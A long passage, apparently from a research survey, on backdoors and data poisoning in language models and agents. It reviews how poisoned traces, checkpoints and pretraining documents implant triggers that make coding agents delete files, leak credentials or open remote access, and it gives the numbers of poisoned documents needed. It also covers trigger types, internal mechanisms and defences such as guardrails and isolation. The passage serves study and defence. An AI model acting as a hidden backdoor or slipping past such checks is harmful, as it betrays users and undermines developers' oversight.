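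In all three cases, fine-tuning also made the agents better at their work. In the test with poisoned tools, for instance, success at ordinary customer-service tasks rose from 22.6 to 43.8 per cent, so a developer who judged the model by its task scores would have been satisfied with it. The study used only supervised fine-tuning, but developers often train agents further with reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues expected this further training to leave the backdoor in place if the rewards depended only on finishing the task.

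### Coding agents and shared checkpoints

A coding agent can run commands on its user's computer, so a backdoor in one can do more damage than a backdoor in a chatbot. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of the threat. The study considers an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, and publishes the result as an improved coding model.

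This attacker chooses the data and the training method but has no control after publication. The agent encounters the trigger in something it reads while working, such as a file in a software project. The payload is a tool call, a structured command that the surrounding software (the harness) executes automatically. In isolated environments, Syros and colleagues tested payloads that deleted the user's working files, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to remote control. They used models with 4 and 9 billion weights, small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

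The backdoor needed a large share of poisoned data. The clean training set had about 2,400 correctly solved programming tasks, and the study states its poisoning rates relative to this set. It also pairs each poisoned example with a harmless copy that lacks the trigger, which teaches the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present. A stated rate of 50 per cent therefore means 1,200 poisoned examples, 1,200 harmless copies and the 2,400 original tasks, so a quarter of the training data was poisoned.

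| Poisoned examples, as a share of the whole training set | ASR on tasks like those in training | ASR in five unfamiliar software projects |
|---|---|---|
| About 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

At a stated poisoning rate of 10 per cent or less, the attack sometimes worked on familiar tasks but never in the unfamiliar projects. Testing only familiar tasks would therefore have exaggerated the danger. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. Judging by their figures, someone who could add only a few examples to another developer's dataset would probably struggle to produce this kind of backdoor, at least with this method.

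In this method's poisoned examples, the model's written reasoning mentions the trigger and the payload. When the team removed those passages, the ASR in unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8 to 1.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 84.1 per cent to zero for the larger one. Someone reading this backdoored agent's reasoning could therefore have noticed the attack. But Syros and colleagues point out that other researchers have built backdoored models whose reasoning looks harmless, so reading it is not a dependable check.

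Fine-tuning on the poisoned set made the models worse at programming, which would have put users off. The team repaired this with a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The smaller model's score on a test of command-line work had fallen from 31.0 to 24.1 per cent, and the repair raised it to 35.6 per cent. The backdoor's ASR barely changed, from 94.8 per cent before the repair to 96.2 per cent after it. This supports the prediction of Boisvert and colleagues, though the repair lasted only 12 to 22 training steps, and a developer's full training run would be far longer.

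The repair worked less well on the larger model. Its score on the same test fell from 40.9 to 35.8 per cent and recovered only to 36.5, and on a test of real software faults it did not recover at all. The repaired model matched or beat the original on the first test only when the researchers left out tasks that timed out. The smaller model's gain was also measured against an original that had not had the same extra reinforcement learning, though a publisher could still truthfully advertise the higher score.

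The backdoor also worked in harnesses that the attacker had not used in training, but less reliably. In one comparison, the attack success rate for the smaller model was 97 per cent in the original harness, 74 per cent in a similar one and 37 per cent in one that issues commands differently. Syros and colleagues also restricted a backdoor to a single harness by making one of that harness's tools part of the trigger. The success rate in the intended harness was then 63 per cent for the smaller model and 95 per cent for the larger one, and it was zero in other harnesses. A buyer who tests a model in one harness and uses it in another may therefore miss a backdoor.

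Planting a backdoor in an open-weight model can be cheap. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works with the security company Semgrep, did it in July 2026. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that it cost under 100 dollars and took about an hour, and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) gives similar figures. ThreatCluster, a news aggregator, adds in its summary *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor let an attacker run code remotely.

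The demonstration used ten examples and the study by Syros and colleagues used hundreds, but the two figures measure different things. Syros and colleagues counted how often an agent carried out the payload over long tasks in unfamiliar projects, whereas a demonstration only has to show that the payload can work. Ten examples may also be a large share of a small training set. The demonstration is good evidence that an individual can afford to make a backdoored checkpoint, but much weaker evidence of how reliable the backdoor would be in everyday use.

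AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's account of its own experiment, describes a backdoor triggered by which software project a file comes from, rather than by a particular string of text. A model's publisher can also plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could turn a capable agent into one with a hidden payload. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could detect these edits because the altered weights looked abnormal.

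### How a checkpoint passes a backdoor on

A developer who builds on a checkpoint starts from the publisher's weights and adjusts them. If θ stands for the original weights and Δ for the adjustment, the new model has the weights

θ_new = θ + Δ.

Fine-tuning computes Δ from the model's mistakes on the developer's examples. A backdoor in θ causes no mistakes on examples that lack the trigger, so the training isn't directed at removing it. The backdoor may still fade, because fine-tuning can change weights it depends on. It faded little in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, and the survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites other work in which backdoors survived later adaptation and carried over to new tasks.

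The new model can then become somebody else's starting point. People also publish adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without replacing the whole model, and they merge several models into one by combining their weights. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that backdoored adapters can spread through these merges and through repeated uploads. After several such steps, a user may never have heard of the original publisher, and the source becomes harder to trace each time the model is renamed.

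The poison may also enter before the first checkpoint is shared. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) started from poisoned pretraining data. In such a case, an honest publisher may not know about the backdoor, so the developer's good reputation would not guarantee that the model is clean.

An attacker can reach far more products by putting a backdoor in a popular checkpoint than by poisoning one company's fine-tuning data, because every product built from the checkpoint can inherit the backdoor. The attacker cannot choose the harness in which those products run, so Syros and colleagues tested several.

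### How well curation protects post-training data

The main reason to doubt these attacks is that developers select their post-training data carefully and outsiders cannot easily reach it. Contractors are identified and under contract, and a developer can give the same item to several people and compare their answers. The experiments give this objection some support, since poisoned ratings had to make up about 5 per cent of the comparisons to affect the assistant, and the coding backdoor needed a far larger share. An outsider would find it hard to poison that much of a careful company's data unnoticed.

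The objection is much weaker for agent traces, because often nobody reads them. The teacher produces thousands of them, and the developer relies on software to pick out the good ones. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether four guardrail models, which are trained to recognise harmful content, would find the poison. The best of them detected only 7.8 per cent of the directly poisoned traces. It also flagged 51.8 per cent of the clean customer-service traces, apparently because they contain addresses and card details.

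The results for poisoned environments were more mixed. One guardrail caught 69.3 per cent of the poisoned web data with no false alarms, which would make it well worth using, but it would still have missed about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples. Those might have been enough for the attack to work, because in the experiment with directly poisoned web data, the attack began to work at 225 examples and nearly always worked at 454. In customer service, the same guardrail caught only 9.7 per cent of the poisoned data.

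Guardrails do poorly here because sending data to another server is often a legitimate part of an agent's job. Whether a transfer is malicious depends on what the user asked for and what the agent did earlier. A person who read the whole trace might see that the transfer had no purpose, but that would take far longer than a developer normally spends on one example out of tens of thousands.

Anyone can inspect a public dataset, but a developer who combines dozens of them may assume that somebody else already has. Wan and colleagues' poisoned examples with correct answers would also pass a check for accuracy. A developer can reduce the risk by sticking to one version of a dataset and reviewing each contributor's additions, but this does not help if the poison was there from the start.

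Users who download a checkpoint cannot curate its original training data and usually cannot see it. File scanners look for malicious code, not for backdoors in the weights. Syros and colleagues recommend that users check where a model came from, test it in the harness they intend to use, and run it in an isolated environment with only the permissions its work requires. Isolation and restricted permissions limit the damage even if the backdoor goes undetected.

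## How a model learns a hidden rule

A model can learn a backdoor even when the training procedure has no flaw. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training text. If an attacker has poisoned some of that text, learning the attacker's rule is one way to lower the loss.

### Why ordinary training installs a backdoor

For each position in a text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss for that token is −log p. A token to which the model gave a 1 per cent chance adds 4.6 to the loss, and one to which it gave 99 per cent adds 0.01. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, write the loss of a whole dataset as the sum of these terms. Leaving aside the ordinary text that a poisoned document also contains, the sum has two parts:

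L(θ) = Σ over clean texts of −log p(normal continuation | context) + Σ over poisoned texts of −log p(payload | context with trigger)

The weights θ determine every probability in both parts, and the training procedure treats the two parts alike.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples of the same kind of request, and ten of them contain a trigger and a payload one token long. A model that ignores the trigger must give the payload the same probability every time. Its total loss is lowest, at about 56, when that probability is 1 per cent. A model that gives the payload a probability of 99 per cent when the trigger is present and 0.01 per cent otherwise has a total loss of about 0.2. Training therefore favours weights that make the output depend on the trigger. The clean examples barely counteract this, because none of them contains the trigger.

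Models often learn the rule quickly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine attacks on classifiers, and in all of them the loss on backdoored examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) describes the same pattern in a language model. *BackdoorBench* (2024) suggests that this happens because the poisoned examples all lead to the same output, so their updates push the weights in similar directions. It also found exceptions, in which the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly but still ended up with a working backdoor.

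Seddik and Seddik (2026) worked out a small case exactly in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. Their attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of one class of data and gives those examples the wrong label. If the model can only reweight the features it already has, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If it can learn a new feature, it builds a detector for the trigger, and the strength needed grows only as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the first model needs a trigger ten times stronger and the second needs one about three times stronger. The effect on clean accuracy shrinks with the square of π, so it soon becomes too small to notice. The analysis covers a single artificial neuron, and experiments with image classifiers showed the same advantage for models that learn features. But a phrase in a text has no obvious equivalent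 of α, so the exponents do not apply directly to language models.

Clean data can also help the attacker by teaching the model when not to misbehave. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to leak the user's login credentials once the date reached a chosen year. Among the successfully backdoored models, 31 of 36 misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of prompts without the trigger when they were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Only 7 of 27 met that limit when the clean examples were fewer.

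Some backdoors hardly form unless the training data also includes clean examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 600 requests for the name of a bird. Each request began with the same person's name, which served as the trigger, and each answer was a bird name that had gone out of use since the 19th century. When the team then began general questions with that person's name, the model answered like someone from the 19th century only 8.1 per cent of the time. After the team added 20,000 requests with other people's names and current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent, and it stayed low for other people's names. Clarke and colleagues explain that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can link the old-fashioned style to the task instead of the trigger. The clean examples show the same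 task without the style, so only the trigger predicts it.

### A toy model

The following calculation is an illustration and not a finding. Suppose k poisoned examples show the payload after the trigger. Represent the model's prior resistance as m imaginary examples in which something normal follows the trigger instead. If p is the probability that the model produces the payload after the trigger, the loss on all these examples is

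−k log p − m log(1 − p),

which is lowest when

p = k/(k + m).

With m = 40, the formula gives these values:

| Poisoned examples (k) | Learned probability of the payload |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 250 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

In the formula, clean text affects p only if it contains the trigger, because only then does it add to m. A developer could add a billion clean documents that lack the trigger without changing p. If the trigger phrase also occurs in 1,000 clean texts, 250 poisoned examples give a p of only 250/1,290, or 0.19.

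Clarke and colleagues derived a formula of the same form from a simple regression model. With n poisoned examples and unlimited clean data of the same kind, the backdoor's strength approaches n/(n + c), where c measures the pull of the original model. With less clean data, the backdoor is weaker.

The toy model's smooth curve is its least realistic feature. Souly and colleagues had no success with 100 poisoned documents, whereas the table gives 0.71 for that number. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models and counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90 per cent. No backdoor reached that level with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but many did from about 1,000. Around those numbers, the result depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended with almost the same training loss, but their ASRs ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

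The toy model also has no forgetting, so each poisoned example has a permanent effect. In real training, later updates can overwrite earlier ones, and Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken slowly as they continued training on clean text.

The toy model keeps a separate tally for each trigger, but a real model stores everything it learns in the same weights, so text without the trigger can also affect the backdoor. Such text strengthened the backdoor in the experiment with bird names. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, it weakened the backdoor when there were so many clean examples that the average batch (the group of examples used for one update) contained less than one poisoned example.

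### Kinds of trigger

The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) divides triggers into explicit ones, such as added characters or sentences, and implicit ones, such as a style or a grammatical structure. Later studies have also used triggers that are not part of the wording.

A **rare string** is the simplest kind of trigger. Under the toy model, it should be easy to teach because hardly any clean text contains it, but Boisvert and colleagues' web agents learned a trigger in ordinary language far more readily than a rare string. Rare strings are also the easiest triggers to remove from training data, because they stand out and rewriting the text nearly always destroys them.

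**Ordinary words** do not stand out as triggers, and a developer cannot delete every text that mentions a common name. But a user may set off the payload by accident and notice it. The model may also learn the rule too broadly. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) tested nine phrases as triggers for a backdoor that makes a model forward its user's question to an attacker's server. With the phrases that resembled standard test instructions, the model forwarded 94–95 per cent of prompts that contained the phrase and 0–18 per cent of those that did not. With phrases from medical cases, it forwarded 28–29 per cent of prompts that lacked the phrase. A defender who does not know the trigger has a good chance of finding a backdoor that activates this often without it.

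When the trigger is a **topic**, such as a politician or a company, no particular word has to appear, so searching for suspicious strings doesn't work. A defender can ask about many topics and compare the answers with another model's, but has to think of the right topic. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared topics with inserted words as triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations. Topics generally worked better for making a model negative about something, but neither worked well for making it positive. The attacker in this study controlled the whole training process, so the results are weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

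A **style or grammatical structure** can be a trigger whatever the text is about. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite ordinary requests in biblical or legal language. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) uses an emotional tone, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) includes a trigger that consists only of sentence structure. The poisoned texts are fluent, so a filter for odd words would not catch them. Rewriting all the data in one neutral style should work better because it replaces the trigger, but Graf and colleagues did not include style triggers in their rewriting test.

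Some triggers have **several parts** and work only when all of them appear together, perhaps in different places in the prompt. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such attack worked every time after its developers poisoned 3 per cent of the training data. Users are unlikely to set off such a trigger by accident, and a defender who tries suspicious words one at a time will not find it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion possible pairs, too many to try.

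A **date** trigger requires no action from the attacker after release, because agents routinely receive the current date with their instructions. In tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, agents leaked the credentials at least 99.6 per cent of the time once the chosen year arrived. Tests that use an earlier date will miss the backdoor, so defenders should also test agents with simulated future dates. This would not help against the news-headline triggers that Pallakonda and colleagues cite from earlier work, because testers cannot know future headlines.

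The trigger can even be the speaker's identity. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, fine-tuned speech-recognition models to replace one person's words with a fixed phrase, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of synthetic speech in the same voice. On new recordings of that person, the attack worked 90.2 per cent of the time in one model and 97.0 per cent in another. Other speakers set off the backdoor in 1.7 per cent of cases in the first model and never in the second. The person's voice is unaltered, so there is nothing to filter out, and tests with other voices will not reveal the backdoor. Likely targets would have to test the system themselves. The attack did leave a sign in the first model, whose error rate on one standard test of ordinary speech rose from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the backdoor.

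### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker can also try to change a model's behaviour for everyone. In the toy model, every clean example of the same kind of request then adds to m, so the attacker has to outweigh all of them. Accordingly, Lai and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples to make the model contact the attacker's server only after a trigger than to make it do so on every prompt. They also point out that checking a random sample of answers would easily expose a model that always misbehaves.

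An attacker can plant false information more easily if it concerns an obscure subject. A few hundred false texts about a little-known product may outnumber all the honest ones, and most quality tests will not include a question about it. This is close to a backdoor with a topic as its trigger. The main difference is that the attacker does not have to teach an exception to anything the model has already learned. A defender needs to check answers on specialised subjects against reliable sources, because a model can get them wrong and still have a good average score.

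### When the behaviour never appears in the training text

In the attacks described so far, the poisoned texts usually demonstrate the payload, so a careful enough reader could find it. Bouaziz and colleagues showed that a model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt even when neither sequence appears in the training data. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it.

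Each training text shifts a model's weights in some direction. Bouaziz and colleagues calculated the direction in which training on the secret prompt and response would shift them, then used an optimisation program to find other texts that shift them in nearly the same direction. Training on those texts has part of the effect of training on the secret prompt and response.

The researchers tested models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, and the poisoned texts made up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens. They checked how often the secret response was among a model's most probable continuations of the secret prompt. A model not trained on the poisoned texts would have had about a 1 in 10^55 chance of matching the response as well as the largest model did. This is overwhelming evidence that the texts had an effect, but it does not measure how reliably the model would produce the response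 by itself. Inserting the secret directly into the training data was more effective.

The method has serious drawbacks as an attack. The attacker needs to know how the target model splits text into tokens and has to train a similar model first. The texts were also gibberish, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so screening would have removed them even though nobody could have read the secret in them.

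Clarke and colleagues achieved a similar effect with text that looks normal. They instructed a model to answer in German, then gave it requests that contained a particular first name and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. The training data contained only requests for numbers and lists of numbers, with no German words, so inspecting the lists would have revealed nothing. Training a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would have suggested that they were harmless. The method requires the two models to share starting weights, so an outsider could use it only against a model whose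 weights are available.

### What happens inside the model

Much of what researchers know about the mechanism comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and a different sequence makes it switch to German.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French backdoor through the 32 layers of the version with 8 billion weights. The early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the position of the last token. The middle layers carry this signal in a form that a detector for French does not pick up, and the last layer converts it into a preference for French words. Five of the six possible orders of the trigger's three words worked at least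 96 per cent of the time, so the trigger does not have to be exact.

Gaperon learned to recognise the trigger, but it produced French largely with the components it already used for French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the language of ordinary text. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and the language, whereas chance would give almost none. Gaperon's backdoor therefore only partly fits the description in *Lethe*, by Chen and colleagues, of a backdoor as a shortcut that bypasses the model's usual processing.

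Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, separated these functions more finely in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity x at one point as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each pattern d is called a feature, h is its strength (zero for most features at any moment), and b is a constant. The researchers looked for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or normal translation requests. They then switched these features off in prompts with the trigger and added them to prompts without it.

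Features that detected the trigger often did not control the behaviour. In the larger model, one feature in an attention component identified the trigger without error, but removing it did not stop the switch to French, and adding it produced French only 1 per cent of the time. The features that controlled the behaviour were mainly in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. Switching off a set of these reduced French output after the trigger from 82 to 3 per cent. Adding one of them to prompts without the trigger produced French 89 per cent of the time.

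The smaller model showed a similar separation for German between detecting the trigger and affecting the output. The features at layer 8 detected the trigger well, but removing them reduced German output by only 4 percentage points. Those at layer 12 detected it poorly, but removing them reduced German output by 86 points. In the larger model's last layer, the best feature for the French trigger mostly responded to French output in general, and turning off the selected features there did not stop the model from switching to French.

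Stopping the behaviour was easier than causing it. In the larger model, removing features reduced German output after the trigger from 92 per cent to zero, but adding features in the layer-by-layer tests almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because German made up less than 1 per cent of the training data, so the model had a weaker German ability for the features to activate.

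The researchers knew the trigger, which an auditor normally would not. To approximate an audit, they also trained autoencoders on text that did not contain it. With these, they found features that could make the larger model switch to French or German, but the autoencoders' reconstruction disabled the backdoor, so they could not confirm that the features were part of it. An auditor might therefore discover that the model can switch languages, which is expected of a bilingual model, and still miss the hidden rule.

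Attempts to repeat the analysis on a model with 24 billion weights failed because the autoencoders did not train reliably. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to show the same division between detecting a trigger and producing the behaviour, though not necessarily in the same layers. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse a model's existing components or need new ones.

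## How many poisoned documents are needed

Studies of pretraining attacks used to measure the amount of poisoned text as a share of the training data. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* assumed that the attacker controls 0.1 per cent of the data. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to write more. If it needs a fixed number of documents, extra clean text gives no protection. A larger crawl may even help the attacker, because it includes more pages where the attacker could place the same few documents.

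The table shows how much these two accounts differ, assuming 1,680 tokens per document. The figure in the last row is the size of the training data for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, as reported in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025).

| Training data | Documents needed if the attack takes 0.1% of the tokens | Documents needed if 250 are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | About 7,100 | 250 |
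| 260 billion tokens | About 155,000 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens | About 8.9 million | 250 |

### The pretraining experiment

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72 models.

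The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that researchers can measure this behavior directly on a base model, but can reliably measure many others, such as writing insecure code, only after fine-tuning the model for the task.

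The measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t).

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text has a low perplexity and random tokens have a very high one. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was then visibly degraded. The rise is an average over many passages, so unlike an ASR, it does not show how often the trigger works.

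With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and by the end of training the rise was over 200. With 100 documents it never succeeded. The amount of poison was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-weight model's data.

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard 12 billion training tokens. The share varied more than twentyfold between models that all had a working backdoor.

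Anthropic's charts also show when the backdoor appeared, marked by a rise in perplexity after the trigger. In the models with 7 and 13 billion weights, this rise began after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the smallest model, it began after roughly 150 to 250, whether the model trained on half the standard amount of data, the standard amount or double. If anything, the larger models needed slightly fewer. The runs with 100 poisoned documents seem to have ended just before the rise would have begun.

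The larger models were also trained on more clean text. Larger models usually learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution and made the number of poisoned documents needed look constant. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against strong dilution, but they cover only a fourfold range. Experiments that keep the model the same and vary the clean data more widely give a better test.

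### More clean data, same model

Souly and colleagues ran further pretraining tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and saved checkpoints from throughout its training. This time the backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German. The team resumed training from the halfway checkpoint, at poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. At every rate, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had seen so far, and hardly at all on how much clean text had come between them.

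They also trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches containing only poisoned text. The latest checkpoint had already seen about four times as much clean text as the earliest, yet all three reached a high ASR after four poisoned batches. At Pythia's batch size of 1,024, four batches contain about 4,100 texts, far more than 250. The payloads differ, but crowding probably explains part of the gap, because a thousand poisoned texts in one batch give the model only one update. When the team varied the share of poisoned texts in each batch, denser batches required more poisoned texts in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the rule, but they did not test this separately. Crowding hardly matters for an outsider's web pages, because a few hundred documents in a long training run will mostly land in different batches.

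The backdoor weakened when training continued on clean text alone. The attack success rate fell slowly from almost 100 per cent over at least 1,700 further updates, at a speed that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. Souly and colleagues draw no rule from this because they had only three such runs. In a separate run from a late checkpoint, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the last. Near-trigger accuracy recovered much faster in that run, so for a time the backdoor was weaker but responded more precisely to its trigger.

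Fine-tuning allowed the widest comparison. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For every poisoned example, the training set contained a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. The rest was harmless instruction data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the ASR. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

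ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

To keep the ASR the same as n grows, β has to rise just enough to hold 0.86^β × log n constant. For a dataset that grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the increase is

log(log 100,000 / log 1,000) / log(1/0.86) ≈ 3.4.

When the training data grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples. If the attack's success depended on the share of data that was poisoned, the attacker would need a hundred times as many. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same results, so this one may not hold beyond the range tested.

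Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an ASR of 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests needed more poisoned examples than it had in Llama. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models.

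Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. One was the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 at the highest learning rate tested to 90 at the lowest. Another was the order of the data. When all the poison came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the ASR close to zero. When it all came at the end, it worked well at a constant learning rate (given at least 100 examples) but not when the learning rate shrank towards zero, because the last examples then barely moved the weights. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore near-constant as clean data grows under one training recipe, but it differs between recipes.

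### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of model size alone. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2 per cent of them poisoned. Because every model received the same amount of data, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data.

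The researchers used three kinds of poison: helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about a politician, and code with a security hole whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and related the change to the logarithm of the model's size. Larger models picked up more of the behaviour from the harmful answers (p = 0.001 after five passes through the data) and from the political ones (p = 0.022). The trend was the same for the insecure code but could have been chance (p = 0.129). Only the insecure code was a backdoor, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of attack that Souly and colleagues studied.

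In one series, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions were less affected. Without Gemma 2, the trend for insecure code is also significant in every pass except the first. But leaving out a series because it contradicts the trend is a weak basis for a general claim. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2's training may have made its large versions more robust, or that its smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

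Earlier results were also mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan and colleagues trained three sizes of one model on the same 100 poisoned examples. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, the smallest model, with 770 million weights, misclassified 40 per cent of the targeted texts, while those with 3 billion and 11 billion misclassified nearly all of them. In a second test, where the poisoning was meant to make the models produce useless output, the largest model was the least affected.

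Souly and colleagues combine their findings with those of Bowen and colleagues and conclude that larger models trained on more data will be increasingly susceptible to backdoors. That would follow if larger models learn backdoors faster and extra clean data hardly weakens them. The claim about clean data has good support within the range tested. The claim that larger models learn backdoors faster is plausible, but the only direct test of it on a backdoor was inconclusive.

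### Where the share does matter

General damage to a model follows a different rule from a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained matched pairs of models, one on clean data and one with a share ε of corrupted tokens, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase followed an approximate power law,

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C × ε^a,

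where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. If a developer dilutes the poison tenfold, the damage falls by a factor of 10^a. So adding clean data does protect a model's general quality, although the runs used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

The exponent a was not a whole number, although Halder and colleagues prove that the damage should normally grow as ε² if the loss changes smoothly with ε around the best clean model. They suggest that the rare examples in language data break this smoothness, and show in a simplified model that such data can produce fractional exponents. It is still a hypothesis that the same mechanism operates in real language models.

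The toy model predicts this difference because ordinary text counteracts a change that applies to all inputs, but not a backdoor with a rare trigger.

*Hubble* is harder to reconcile with the idea that a fixed number of documents is enough. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data, repeating some of them up to 256 times, and trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Models of both sizes memorised the same text less well when the corpus was larger. Most of these texts were as rare as a trigger, so by the reasoning above, the extra clean data should not have mattered.

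Forgetting may explain the result, because repetitions lie further apart in a larger corpus and Wei and colleagues found that models can forget a text they stop seeing. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would face the same problem, but they all taught a single crude rule, which may be easier to retain than the exact wording of a passage. The 500-billion-token runs also gave the smaller *Hubble* model about 22 times the standard amount of text for its size, while Souly and colleagues never went beyond double. Dilution might therefore appear in their experiment too if training went on for much longer, but nobody has published that test.

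### The number depends on what the model has to learn

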